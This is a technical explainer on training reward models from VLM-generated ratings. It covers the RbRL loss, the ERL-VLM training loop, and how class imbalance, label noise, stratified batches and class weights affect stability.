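# Data imbalance and label noise in reward learning from model-generated ratings

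## How a reward model is trained on ratings from another model

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to increase its total reward over time. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula that turns a robot's camera images into a measure of how clean a table is. For tasks like this, researchers train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict how good a piece of behaviour is, and use its output as the reward.

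A reward model learns from graded examples of behaviour. Researchers now often get these grades from a second AI model, which rates what the agent did as "bad", "average" or "good". Such grades are easy to collect in large numbers, but they can make training unstable because some grades are far more common than others and some are wrong.

Reward learning is older than AI graders. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a person cannot act as the reward function directly, because an agent may need thousands of hours of experience. They asked people to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions and trained a network to extend those judgements to the rest. With 700 judgements, the agent performed nearly as well on simulated robotics tasks as it did with the true reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*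 (2023) divides the procedure into four repeating phases: collect behaviour, obtain judgements on it, fit the reward model, and improve the policy. Later methods mostly keep this cycle but change who judges and what form the judgement takes.

### Ratings and preference labels

The unit of judgement is a segment, a stretch of the agent's behaviour that can be as short as one image or as long as many time steps. Christiano and colleagues collected preference labels: a person watched two short clips and marked the better one. To learn from such labels, they modelled the probability that a person prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ² as

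$$\hat{P}(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^2)}}$$

where R̂(σ) is the sum of the predicted rewards over the segment. If the first segment's sum is higher by one, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers it. Only the difference between the sums matters. With clips of equal length, adding ten to every predicted reward leaves every probability as it was, so preference labels cannot fix where "good" begins.

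A rating is an absolute grade for a single segment on a short ordered scale. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed learning rewards from such grades in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a method called RbRL. They argued that a preference between two segments carries only one bit of information, doesn't show how much better the preferred segment is, and gives a person no way to report that both are poor. In their study, 20 participants gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 preference labels, and found the comparisons more demanding.

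Christiano and colleagues had reported that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. This conflicts less than it seems to with White and colleagues' finding, because their participants chose between just two grades, which is much easier than giving a free numerical score. When one of the researchers tried scales of two to eight grades on a simulated running task, three to seven worked better than two or eight, though this rests on one expert rater and three runs per scale. White and colleagues acknowledge that training on ratings does not separate two segments with the same grade, so the learned reward may be coarser than one learned from comparisons.

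### Why AI models replaced human raters

The main reason to use ratings from a model instead of a person is money. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a preference label on text costs about $0.06 from a language model and about $0.67 from a person. The estimate leaves out the costs of training human annotators and setting up the AI labelling, so the ratio of more than ten to one is rough. Using a model also saves people time. A robotics experiment described below uses up to 10,000 ratings in one training run, which would take a person about twelve hours without a break at the pace of White and colleagues' participants.

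For behaviour recorded on camera, the rater model is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Using AI ratings in place of human ones assumes that the AI model's judgement is a proxy for the human one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) frames this as a statistical question of how closely the two match and how the proxy's bias affects whatever learns from it. In robotics the match is still imperfect. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 VLMs as judges of 2,831 episodes from real robots and found none that did well across all tasks.

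### Predicting a grade or predicting a number

A network can learn from graded segments by classification or regression. In classification, it treats each grade as a category, called a rating class, and outputs a probability for each one. Training raises the probability of the grade that the rater assigned. In regression, the network outputs one number, and training moves that number towards a target, for instance 0 for "bad", 0.5 for "average" and 1 for "good". Someone therefore has to decide how to space the grades, including whether "average" belongs halfway between "bad" and "good". Plain classification needs no spacing because it ignores the order of the grades. RbRL is a form of classification that keeps the order by deriving the class probabilities from a single predicted return.

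Lee and colleagues compared reward formats on three simulated manipulation tasks by training a VLM to predict success or failure, a progress score from 1 to 5, or a continuous progress value. Agents trained on either kind of progress score did nearly as well as agents with the true reward, while agents trained on the learned success signal did clearly worse. Having intermediate levels mattered more here than whether the scores were discrete or continuous. The simulator computed the training labels, so they contained no rater mistakes, and the comparison doesn't show which format works better with an unreliable VLM.

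### The ERL-VLM loop

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, took RbRL, put a VLM in the place of the human rater, and added corrections for skewed and wrong ratings. They call the result ERL-VLM. Training begins with an untrained policy and an untrained reward model and then cycles through these steps:

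1. The agent acts under its current policy. Each state, image and action goes into a replay buffer, the agent's store of past experience, together with the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. At fixed intervals, the training program draws a set of segments at random from the buffer.
3. The VLM receives each segment with a text description of the task, analyses it and then rates it. The segment and its rating join a growing dataset.
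4. The reward model trains on batches from this dataset.
5. The updated reward model recalculates the reward of every step in the buffer, an operation known as relabelling.
6. The policy trains on the relabelled experience, and the agent returns to acting.

Relabelling is needed because the buffer holds old experience. Without it, the policy would learn from a mixture of rewards from successive versions of the reward model, and two nearly identical steps could have quite different rewards. The stored steps are worth relabelling because SAC and IQL, the algorithms that train the policy, can both learn from experience that earlier policies gathered.

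*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the closest forerunner of ERL-VLM, uses the same cycle, but its VLM compares two images and returns a preference label. Luu and colleagues give several reasons for using ratings instead. A comparison roughly doubles the material the VLM must process, and the VLM may label one segment as better when both are equally poor. Wang and colleagues let the VLM answer that it saw no difference, but they discarded those pairs, so the queries produced no training labels.

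### The two-stage prompt

Luu and colleagues also adopted Wang and colleagues' two-stage prompting of the VLM. For the robot-arm tasks, the first prompt contains one image, the name of the task, and an instruction to focus on the target object and analyse how the image relates to completing the task. The second prompt contains that analysis, a list of the available grades, and an instruction to choose one. Given an image of a half-closed drawer, for example, the VLM might write that the drawer is slightly open and the arm still has to pull it out, and then answer "average".

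The household tasks need more context, so their first prompt gives the VLM a sequence of images with the names of the actions between them, and the VLM describes what changed at each step. In the second prompt, "bad" means that the task is not complete, "good" means that it is, and "average" means that it is partly complete or that the VLM identifies the step as critical, such as the one that brings the target object into view. The VLM then returns a list with one grade for each transition between images.

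The separate analysis appears to help. When Wang and colleagues removed it and asked for the preference label directly, success fell on three of the four tasks they tried. However, they tested only comparisons. Luu and colleagues report no equivalent test for ratings, although they observed that rating quality depends heavily on the analysis.

### Tasks, budgets and the main result

Luu and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, as the rater in all their experiments with simulated agents. They used two sets of tasks, MetaWorld and ALFRED, with three runs for each result.

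| | MetaWorld | ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A robot arm moves objects on a table | A household agent follows written instructions in a kitchen |
| Tasks | Sweep Into, Drawer Open, Soccer | 20 tasks of four types: PickupObject, PutObject, CoolObject, CleanObject |
| What the VLM rates | One image | Each transition in a sequence |
| Queries to the VLM | 50 every 5,000 steps, up to 10,000 | 1,500 in all, about 1,000 of them before online training |
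| Policy algorithm | SAC | A variant of IQL |
| Episodes per evaluation | 10 | 100 |

A MetaWorld run lasts a million steps, so the VLM rates at most about one step in a hundred, and the reward model has to estimate the reward for the rest. The reward model sees only images, while the policy receives the exact positions of the arm, the object and the goal. In both sets of tasks, the reward comes from three networks trained in parallel, a common way to limit the effect of any single network's errors.

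Luu and colleagues compared ERL-VLM with RL-VLM-F and with two methods that compute a reward from the similarity between the agent's images and the task text. ERL-VLM had the highest success rate in six of seven task groups (three MetaWorld tasks and four ALFRED task types). On PickupObject and PutObject, it also beat an agent that received ALFRED's own sparse reward. RL-VLM-F came close on Drawer Open but learned almost nothing in ALFRED.

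The size of ERL-VLM's lead over RL-VLM-F may be misleading. ALFRED tasks come in ordered pairs, and the agent must finish the first, always a PickupObject task, before it can attempt the second. According to Luu and colleagues' project page (2025), RL-VLM-F failed at PickupObject and so never reached the other three task types. Its poor results on all four types therefore reflect one failure. The two methods had equal query budgets, but an ALFRED rating query returns a grade for every transition, while a preference query returns only one label. Luu and colleagues also reran RL-VLM-F and obtained a lower score on Soccer than its creators had published. The comparison is good evidence that ratings make better use of a small number of queries, but it provides little evidence about the corrections for imbalance and noise, because the two methods also use different kinds of feedback.

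### Imbalance, label noise and instability

Luu and colleagues introduced the corrections because plain RbRL often became unstable with VLM ratings, even when the ratings were reasonable. They attributed the instability to data imbalance and label noise.

Imbalance, where one or a few rating classes hold most of the labels, arises easily. In one ALFRED example, an agent picks up a mug from a coffee maker, and Gemini rated ten of the twelve transitions "bad", one "average" and one "good". These ratings are reasonable, since the agent spends most of its time walking across a kitchen. But a reward model that always predicted "bad" would be right on ten of the twelve transitions and useless for guiding the agent. White and colleagues had already identified imbalance as a limitation of human ratings, along with raters becoming tired and inconsistent.

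Label noise means ratings that differ from the grade the behaviour deserves. The errors may be random, as when a VLM rates the same image "good" once and "average" the next time. They may also be systematic, as would happen if a VLM rated every half-open drawer as if it were fully open.

Reward model training can be unstable in three ways: the model may collapse to the most common rating, change sharply from one update to the next, or turn out very differently when the same training is repeated. Wang and colleagues saw what looks like a collapse in a regression baseline trained on VLM scores between 0 and 1. On the drawer task, the learned reward stayed at zero throughout a successful demonstration, probably because most of the training scores were 0.

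Sharp changes in the learned reward are especially damaging in this loop, because relabelling applies each one to the entire buffer and abruptly changes the policy's goal. Christiano and colleagues chose their policy algorithms partly because those algorithms can tolerate a changing reward. They also found that training with learned rewards varied more than training with the true reward, although average performance was similar. Some variation between runs is therefore normal with learned rewards and does not prove that the ratings are faulty. Three runs per result give only a rough estimate of that variation.

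### How a bad reward shapes the next ratings

Unlike a model in ordinary supervised learning, the reward model affects its own training data, because the policy it trains determines which behaviour enters the buffer and gets rated. Suppose the reward model has collapsed to "bad" and gives nearly every image the same low reward. The policy then has no signal to learn from, so the agent keeps failing. The next 50 images mostly show failures, which the VLM correctly rates "bad", and the dataset becomes more skewed.

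Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models only on comparisons from the start of training, so the models had no data on situations the agent reached later. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. New judgements can correct such a reward if they are accurate and varied enough to show what is wrong with it.

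Reward quality also matters for the final policy when the reward model is fixed. In simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on unseen episodes and the performance of the policy trained with it.

Early errors are the hardest to undo. For their Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model before the agent began to learn from it, to lower the risk of an irreversibly bad policy. In ALFRED, Luu and colleagues put three human demonstrations of each task in the buffer and spent about two thirds of their queries before online training began. Their stated aim was to shorten exploration, but the demonstrations also gave the VLM some successes to grade when an untrained agent would have produced hardly any.

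## How the rating loss turns grades into rewards

RbRL trains the reward model by adjusting its network to lower a loss, a formula that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the ratings. To compute the loss, RbRL has to convert the rewards predicted for single steps into a probability for each grade.

### From rewards to class boundaries

The calculation begins by adding up the predicted rewards r̂ over a segment σ of T steps to get its return:

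$$\hat{R}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \hat{r}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later steps count slightly less. White and colleagues used segments of 50 steps in their simulated tests. Luu and colleagues drop the discount in ERL-VLM. For MetaWorld's single images, the return is just the predicted reward.

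Next, the returns are put on a common scale from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest return in the set X of rated segments:

$$\tilde{R}(\sigma) = \frac{\hat{R}(\sigma) - \min_X \hat{R}}{\max_X \hat{R} - \min_X \hat{R}}$$

Adding ten to every return, or doubling every return, does not change the rescaled values. The RbRL loss therefore cannot determine where "good" begins on the reward scale, even though ratings are absolute grades. Preference labels have the same limitation, as described in the previous section. The absolute part of a rating affects the loss only through the number of segments in each class.

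Those numbers determine the class boundaries. Suppose there are n classes, numbered from 0 for the worst. The method sorts the rescaled returns from lowest to highest and places each boundary so that the model puts as many segments in each class as the rater did. If the rater put N_i segments in the classes below class i, the boundary at the bottom of class i lies halfway between two neighbours in the sorted list:

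$$B_i = \frac{\tilde{R}_{(N_i)} + \tilde{R}_{(N_i+1)}}{2}, \qquad B_0 = 0, \quad B_n = 1$$

A class with no ratings gets zero width.

Suppose a rater calls seven of ten segments "bad", two "average" and one "good". Their rescaled returns are 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1. The first boundary falls between the seventh and eighth values, at 0.6, and the second between the ninth and tenth, at 0.9. "Bad" therefore covers 60% of the scale, "average" 30% and "good" 10%.

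White and colleagues match the counts because people give grades in very different proportions, and the model should reproduce the particular rater's proportions. But matching the counts doesn't ensure that the right segments end up in each class. Even an untrained model would put seven of the ten segments in "bad", and they could easily be the wrong seven. The rest of the loss has to correct such errors.

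### From boundaries to probabilities

The probability that the rater would put a segment in class i depends on where its rescaled return lies relative to the two boundaries of that class:

$$Q_\sigma(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde{R}(\sigma) - B_i)(\tilde{R}(\sigma) - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde{R}(\sigma) - B_j)(\tilde{R}(\sigma) - B_{j+1})}}$$

When the return lies between the two boundaries, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. Outside the boundaries, the exponent is negative and falls as the return moves farther from them. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. The constant k, which is set before training, controls how sharply the probabilities respond to the return.

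For the top segment in the example, with k = 1, the exponents are −1 × 0.4 = −0.4 for "bad", −0.4 × 0.1 = −0.04 for "average" and 0 for "good". The probabilities come out at about 0.25, 0.37 and 0.38. The same calculation for some of the other segments gives:

| Rescaled return | Rating | P(bad) | P(average) | P(good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bad | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | bad | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
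| 0.5 | bad | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | average | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | average | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 1 | good | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The final step is the cross-entropy loss, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the rater actually gave and adds this up over the segments:

$$L = -\sum_{\sigma \in X} \log Q_\sigma(c_\sigma)$$

where c_σ is the rating of segment σ.

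The model in this example gives the right class the highest probability for all ten segments. Its average loss is still 0.88, compared with 1.10 for a model that gives every class a probability of one third. If the rater had swapped the grades of the segments at 0.5 and 0.7, the total loss would rise only from 8.81 to 8.99. With k = 1 and three classes, no placement of returns and boundaries can give any class a probability above about 58%, so the loss stays fairly high however well the model does.

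Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that cross-entropy treats the classes as unrelated, although a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. This objection applies less to RbRL, because its class probabilities all depend on one return. For example, the top segment's loss would be 1.01 if the rater had called it "average" and 1.37 if the rater had called it "bad".

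### Why narrow classes are hard to tell apart

The table shows that the model can hardly distinguish "average" from "good", even for the best segment. The reason follows from the formula for Q in a few lines of algebra, though this derivation is not a published result.

Compare the probability of a class with that of the class below it. Both have the same denominator, which cancels, so the logarithm of their ratio (the log-odds) is the difference between their exponents. Both exponents contain the distance from the boundary that the two classes share. With that factor taken out, the return cancels from what remains, leaving:

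$$\log \frac{Q_\sigma(i)}{Q_\sigma(i-1)} = k \times (\tilde{R}(\sigma) - B_i) \times (B_{i+1} - B_{i-1})$$

The log-odds are thus k times the return's distance from the shared boundary times the combined width of the two classes. Narrow classes reduce the magnitude of the log-odds because their combined width is small and a segment inside either class can't be far from the boundary.

In the example, the top segment is 0.1 above the boundary between "average" and "good", and the two classes together are 0.4 wide. With k = 1, the log-odds are 0.04, so the model's probability for "good" is only 1.04 times its probability for "average". With three classes of equal width, the log-odds would be 0.22 and the ratio 1.25.

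The ratings from the ALFRED mug task are more lopsided, with ten transitions rated "bad", one "average" and one "good". If the twelve predicted returns were evenly spaced, the odds of "good" over "average" for the best transition would be 1.006 to 1. Telling a partly finished task from a finished one would then barely affect the loss.

The width of a class depends on the gaps between returns as well as on the counts, so a rare class need not be narrow. Suppose the network doubles the raw return of the top segment in the ten-segment example and leaves the others unchanged. Rescaling keeps that segment at 1 but compresses the rest to between 0 and 0.4. The boundaries move to 0.3 and 0.7, and the probability of "good" for the top segment rises from 0.38 to 0.43. Training can therefore separate a rare class from its neighbours, but the first steps towards this reduce the loss only slightly.

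The derivation also suggests a problem with long rating scales. Doubling the number of equal-width classes halves both the combined width of two neighbours and the typical distance from a boundary. The log-odds fall to a quarter, and k would have to be four times larger to restore them. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) report in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that RbRL gets worse as they change the number of classes. But this scaling can only be part of the explanation, because when White and colleagues used simulated ratings, more classes improved results on a two-legged walking task and worsened them on a four-legged one. They suspected that the cause was the cut-offs they had used to generate the ratings.

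### Which way the loss pushes a return

The probability of a class can peak away from the midpoint between its boundaries, because the formula's denominator changes with the return as well as its numerator. White and colleagues describe the peak as exactly at the midpoint, which is true of the numerator but not always of the whole fraction. In the table above, P(bad) is 0.42 at the middle of the "bad" class and 0.50 at the bottom. In White and colleagues' own example, which uses five equal classes and k = 30, the lowest class has a probability of 76% at its midpoint and 92% at a return of 0.

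The slope of the loss shows what happens in general. Kharyal and colleagues write out its derivative with respect to the return, and because the probabilities add up to one, their expression simplifies. If m_i is the midpoint of class i and the boundaries are held fixed, then for a segment with rating c:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{R}} = 2k \left( \sum_{j} Q_\sigma(j)\, m_j - m_c \right)$$

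The sum is the average of the class midpoints, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Training raises a segment's return if this average is below the midpoint of its assigned class and lowers it if the average is above. No class has a lower midpoint than "bad", so the average for a "bad" segment is always too high and the loss keeps pushing its return towards 0. In the same way, the loss keeps pushing the returns of "good" segments towards 1. Only the classes in between can have a return at which this push stops, and that return need not be the exact midpoint. This limits the criticism by Kharyal and colleagues that RbRL draws all the returns in a class towards its midpoint.

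When k is small, even segments in the middle classes may have no reward at which they settle. In the example with k = 1, the weighted average stays below 0.75, the midpoint of "average", across the whole scale, so the loss pushes "average" segments upwards wherever they are. With k = 30, they would settle near 0.71.

The model can still learn the right order when k = 1, because the pushes differ in strength. At a return of 0.8, the slope pushes a "good" segment up by 0.53, an "average" one up by only 0.13, and a "bad" one down by 0.77. Only the relative movement matters after rescaling. But the order then depends on how the pushes on different segments balance, and therefore on the mix of segments in the data.

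### What k controls

White and colleagues introduce k as a parameter for how noisy the human labels are. A small k amounts to assuming a careless rater, who might give almost any grade to almost any segment. A large k amounts to assuming that the rater rarely strays from the class in which the return falls. For the top segment in the example, the choice makes a great difference:

| k | P(bad) | P(average) | P(good) |
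|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 30 | below 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

Raising k makes narrow classes easier to separate, but it also makes rating mistakes more harmful. Suppose the rater had wrongly called the top segment "bad". With k = 1, the loss on that segment would be 1.37, and its influence on the network would be about one and a half times that of the correctly rated segment at the bottom of the scale. With k = 30, the loss would be over 12, and the bottom segment would fit so well that it had almost no influence, so the wrong rating would affect the network far more than the right one. A dataset that is both skewed and noisy therefore gives reasons both to raise k and to lower it.

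Researchers have not agreed on a value for k. Luu and colleagues leave it out of their published formula, which is the same as setting k to 1. Wu and colleagues used 30 in all their experiments that involved classification and don't report trying other values.

The one direct study of the question is by Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They compared values of k, which they call a confidence index, from 0.1 to 10. With the original formula, k = 1 gave the highest return in four of six sets of results. This only weakly supports the value implied by ERL-VLM. Rose and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress, and their range stops well short of 30. They also used synthetic ratings, which usually come from the simulator's own reward and so contain none of the mistakes that k is supposed to model. The best k for VLM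 ratings could be quite different.

Rose and colleagues also propose an alternative formula based on the distance between the return and the midpoint of each class. The original exponent can be written as k times the difference between the square of half the class width and the square of this distance, so wider classes get a bonus. Using the distance alone would remove the bonus, but it would also move the points where the most likely class changes. In the ten-segment example, these points would shift from 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.525 and 0.85, and the model's class sizes might no longer match the rater's.

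### The whole dataset or one batch

White and colleagues define the lowest return, the highest return and the boundaries over the whole set of rated segments. But neural networks normally train on batches, which are small random samples of the data, and White and colleagues say that in their experiments they minimised the loss on "the respective batch of data". It is therefore unclear whether they computed these values over the whole set or within each batch. In later work from the same group, Rose and colleagues rescale the returns within each batch, and Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, describe RbRL itself as doing so. Luu and colleagues both rescale the returns and compute the boundaries within each batch.

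A likely reason is the amount of computation the original definition would take. Every update changes the network and therefore every return, so the network would have to process all the rated segments again after each update. In MetaWorld that could mean up to 10,000 images.

The two versions are not equivalent. If the segment rated "average" in the example, with a return of 0.7, is in a batch with two "bad" segments at 0.1 and 0.3 and the "good" one at 1, its rescaled return is 0.67 and the boundaries are 0.44 and 0.83. In a batch with a "bad" segment at 0.5, another "average" one at 0.8 and the "good" one at 1, its rescaled return is 0.40 and the boundaries are 0.2 and 0.8. With k = 30, the first batch would push the segment's return slightly down and the second would push it slightly up, even though the segment, its rating and the network are the same in both.

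Larger batches reduce this effect, and Luu and colleagues use 512 segments at a time in MetaWorld. But the highest and lowest predicted returns still set the scale for all the others, so one extreme prediction can squeeze the rest together. The boundaries between rare classes can also be unreliable, because they depend on the few examples of those classes in the batch. In a batch with only "bad" ratings, rescaling still stretches the returns from 0 to 1, although the ratings don't show which segments are better.

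## Why ratings are skewed, what skew does, and how balancing repairs it

The most obvious source of imbalance is that an agent that has just started training fails at almost everything, so most of its ratings are "bad". Luu and colleagues saw this early in their runs.

Rose and colleagues think class imbalance also explains why RbRL gets worse on some tasks when the scale has more grades. They point out that rating usually happens near the start of training, when a random policy produces segments of uneven quality that fill the classes unequally. But they don't report how many segments fell into each class, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

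### Other sources of skew

The rating scale can produce skew. Researchers who simulate a rater often divide the range of the true reward into equal intervals, one per grade. If the range runs from 0 to 50 and there are six grades, every segment that scores below 8.3 gets the lowest grade, and a weak agent may produce only such segments. Rose and colleagues varied the assumed maximum from 15 to 30 on a simulated running task, with five runs per setting. With the original RbRL formula, a maximum of 25 worked best for two grades and 20 for six. Lowering the maximum lowers the cut-offs, so more segments reach the upper grades. The cut-offs clearly matter, but without the number of segments in each grade, it is hard to say how much of the effect came from skew.

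Success may also occupy only a small part of each episode. Even in a perfect ALFRED episode, the task is incomplete at nearly every transition before the last one. Luu and colleagues found that the share of "good" ratings rose over training in the three MetaWorld tasks. In ALFRED, the share of "average" ratings rose but the share of "good" ratings hardly changed, because a successful episode usually adds just one "good" rating, at its final step. Learning the task well can therefore reduce the skew in MetaWorld but not in ALFRED.

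Even in MetaWorld this takes time, because the training program draws segments from the agent's whole stored experience. If the agent fails for 200,000 steps and then produces "good" images half the time for the next 200,000, only a quarter of the stored images are "good".

Datasets of robot recordings are usually skewed the other way. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million real-robot episodes, consists of demonstrations, which people record to show how a task should be done. Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on episodes from it and gave every episode the top score of 5.

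The direction of the skew depends partly on whether the rater grades single images or whole episodes. Luu and colleagues also used demonstrations in their tests on a real robot arm, 50 for each task, but Gemini rated single images from them. The first images of a successful demonstration show an unfinished task, so one recording can supply both low and high ratings, whereas a rater grading the whole episode would give it a single top score.

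### A batch with only one grade

Rescaling stretches the returns from 0 to 1 even when every rating in a batch is "bad" (see the previous section), and the class boundaries make this problem worse.

Take a three-grade scale and a batch of "bad" ratings. The first boundary should lie halfway between the highest "bad" return and the next return up, but there is no next return. A class without ratings has zero width and the last boundary is always 1, so both empty classes shrink to a point at the top of the scale:

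$$B_0 = 0, \qquad B_1 = B_2 = B_3 = 1$$

"Bad" now covers the entire scale. With these boundaries, the log-odds of "bad" over either empty class become

$$\log \frac{Q_\sigma(\text{bad})}{Q_\sigma(\text{average})} = \log \frac{Q_\sigma(\text{bad})}{Q_\sigma(\text{good})} = k\,(1 - \tilde{R}(\sigma))$$

and the probability of "bad" is

$$Q_\sigma(\text{bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-k(1 - \tilde{R}(\sigma))}}$$

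This probability falls as the return rises, although nothing in the ratings distinguishes one segment from another. Here is what happens to four images with almost identical predicted rewards, all rated "bad":

| Predicted reward | Rescaled return | P(bad), k = 1 | Loss, k = 1 | P(bad), k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 0.502 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.503 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
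| 0.510 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.33 |

The reward model correctly gave nearly the same reward to four images with the same grade. Yet the loss for the fourth image is as high as if the model had guessed at random among the three grades. Changing k does not change that loss, because the formula gives one third at a return of 1 for any k.

The slope of the loss is k × (1 − P(bad)), which is always positive, so the loss pushes all four rescaled returns down. They can't all go down, because rescaling always sets the highest to 1 and the lowest to 0. The loss can fall only if the two images in between move towards 0, and it would be lowest with one image at 1 and the other three at 0. If the software calculates gradients through the rescaling step, the update also raises the raw reward of the top image. The reward model then learns to favour one failure over the other three, with no basis in the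 ratings.

The push is also strong because the four raw rewards span only 0.01, which makes the slope with respect to them 100 times the slope with respect to the rescaled returns. As the model comes closer to treating equal segments equally, the rescaling magnifies the remaining differences more.

Luu and colleagues blame the instability of plain RbRL partly on single-class batches, which they say disrupt the choice of class boundaries. But with the batch size they report, 512 ratings, such batches should be rare unless the dataset is extremely skewed. If 2% of the ratings in a large dataset are not "bad", a random batch contains only "bad" ratings about three times in 100,000. The chance rises to 0.6% if 1% of the ratings are not "bad", and to 60% if 0.1% are not. The problem therefore arises mostly in the first few feedback sessions, when the dataset may contain only "bad" ratings.

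### A batch with a few rare grades

Once some better ratings arrive, the problem becomes milder but remains. Suppose a batch of 512 has 500 "bad" ratings, 8 "average" and 4 "good", and the returns are evenly spaced. "Average" and "good" together take up about 0.02 of the scale.

Narrow neighbouring classes are hard to tell apart, as the log-odds formula showed, and this weakens training. If an "average" and a "good" segment have the same return, the slope of the loss pushes the return of the "good" one up harder, by k times the combined width of the two classes. With k = 1 and three classes of equal width, this difference would be 0.67. In this batch the two classes are so narrow that it is 0.02, about thirty times smaller. Training therefore raises the returns of partly finished and finished tasks together and hardly separates them.

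"Bad" is a wide class, so the pushes on a "bad" and an "average" segment still differ by close to 1. But only 12 of the 512 segments push upwards, so the network has to learn what better behaviour looks like from those 12.

High agreement with the rater can hide all this. Because RbRL matches the class sizes to the rater's counts, an untrained network that picked its 500 "bad" segments at random would still agree with the rater on about 95% of the batch.

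Luu and colleagues found that in Drawer Open, a reward model trained on ordinary random batches tended to keep predicting the most common rating, and performance suffered. Each of the two mechanisms above would make this more likely, but the published results don't separate their effects.

### Stratified batches

The first correction in ERL-VLM is stratified sampling, which draws each training batch from every rating class instead of at random from the whole dataset.

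With 500 "bad", 8 "average" and 4 "good" ratings in the dataset, a batch of 512 split evenly would contain about 171 of each. The program would have to repeat the rare ones, so each "good" image would appear about 43 times. If the current returns are spread evenly, the boundaries then lie near one third and two thirds, and the difference between the pushes on "average" and "good" segments is again about 0.67. Stratified sampling in RbRL therefore increases the number of rare examples and also moves the boundaries, because it changes the counts.

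The effect of balancing depends on each class's share of the batch. Luu and colleagues say that every batch includes samples from all classes, but they don't give the proportions. A batch with one "good" segment and 511 others could include every class and still leave the "good" class very narrow. Kharyal and colleagues' R4, which replaces the RbRL loss with one based on ranks, draws exactly one trajectory from each class, so the shares are always equal.

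White and colleagues wanted each class's share to match the rater's own proportions. Equal shares break that match, but this probably matters little to the agent, because the policy learns from the predicted rewards and never uses the class boundaries.

A more serious problem with repetition is that the network may memorise the four "good" images without learning what a finished task looks like, because forty-three copies of an image contain no more information than one. If the VLM mislabelled one of the four, about a quarter of the "good" examples in every batch are wrong.

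Another possible repair is to compute the rescaling and the boundaries over the whole dataset, as in the original definition. An all-"bad" batch could then no longer fill the entire scale, because the scale would also cover the better-rated segments outside the batch. To save computation, the program could update the boundaries once per feedback session instead of after every batch, but they would then be slightly outdated. The rare classes would still be narrow, because the counts in the whole dataset are skewed too. Luu and colleagues report no test of this alternative, so its benefit is unknown.

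### Class weights

The second correction leaves the batch alone and multiplies each segment's loss by a weight that is larger for rarer classes. The usual choice is inverse-frequency weighting. With N ratings in total, n classes and N_i ratings in class i, the weight of class i is

$$w_i = \frac{N}{n\,N_i}$$

The weights for the batch above are 0.34 for "bad", 21.3 for "average" and 42.7 for "good". Each weight multiplied by the number of segments in its class gives the same total, about 171. In an ordinary classifier, this weighting has much the same average effect as drawing equal numbers from each class.

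In RbRL, the weights enlarge the push on each rare segment, but they don't restore the difference between the pushes that "average" and "good" should receive. The boundaries depend on the counts, which the weights leave unchanged, so the two grades still share 0.02 of the scale.

Class weights can even work against the order of the grades. Suppose the batch has 4 "average" and 8 "good" ratings instead of the reverse. With k = 1, the unweighted loss pushes a segment in the middle of the scale up by 0.43 if its rating is "average" and by 0.46 if it is "good". After weighting, the figures are about 18 and 10, so each "average" segment is pushed up nearly twice as hard as each "good" one because "average" is rarer. This follows from the formula for the slope, but nobody has published an experiment on it. Equal shares avoid the problem because classes of the same size get the same weight.

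### Correcting twice

Luu and colleagues report using both stratified sampling and a weighted loss, with weights based on class frequency. Whether this combination is harmful depends on which frequencies they mean.

If the program computes class weights from a stratified batch with equal class shares, every weight is 1 and the weighting has no effect. If it computes them from the dataset, it corrects the same imbalance twice. Under ordinary random sampling, the 500 "bad" ratings have 125 times the total weight of the 4 "good" ones. Stratified sampling alone makes the totals equal. Adding the dataset weights gives the "good" class 125 times the total weight of the "bad" class, reversing the original skew. A reward model could then give high rewards to failures with very little increase in its loss.

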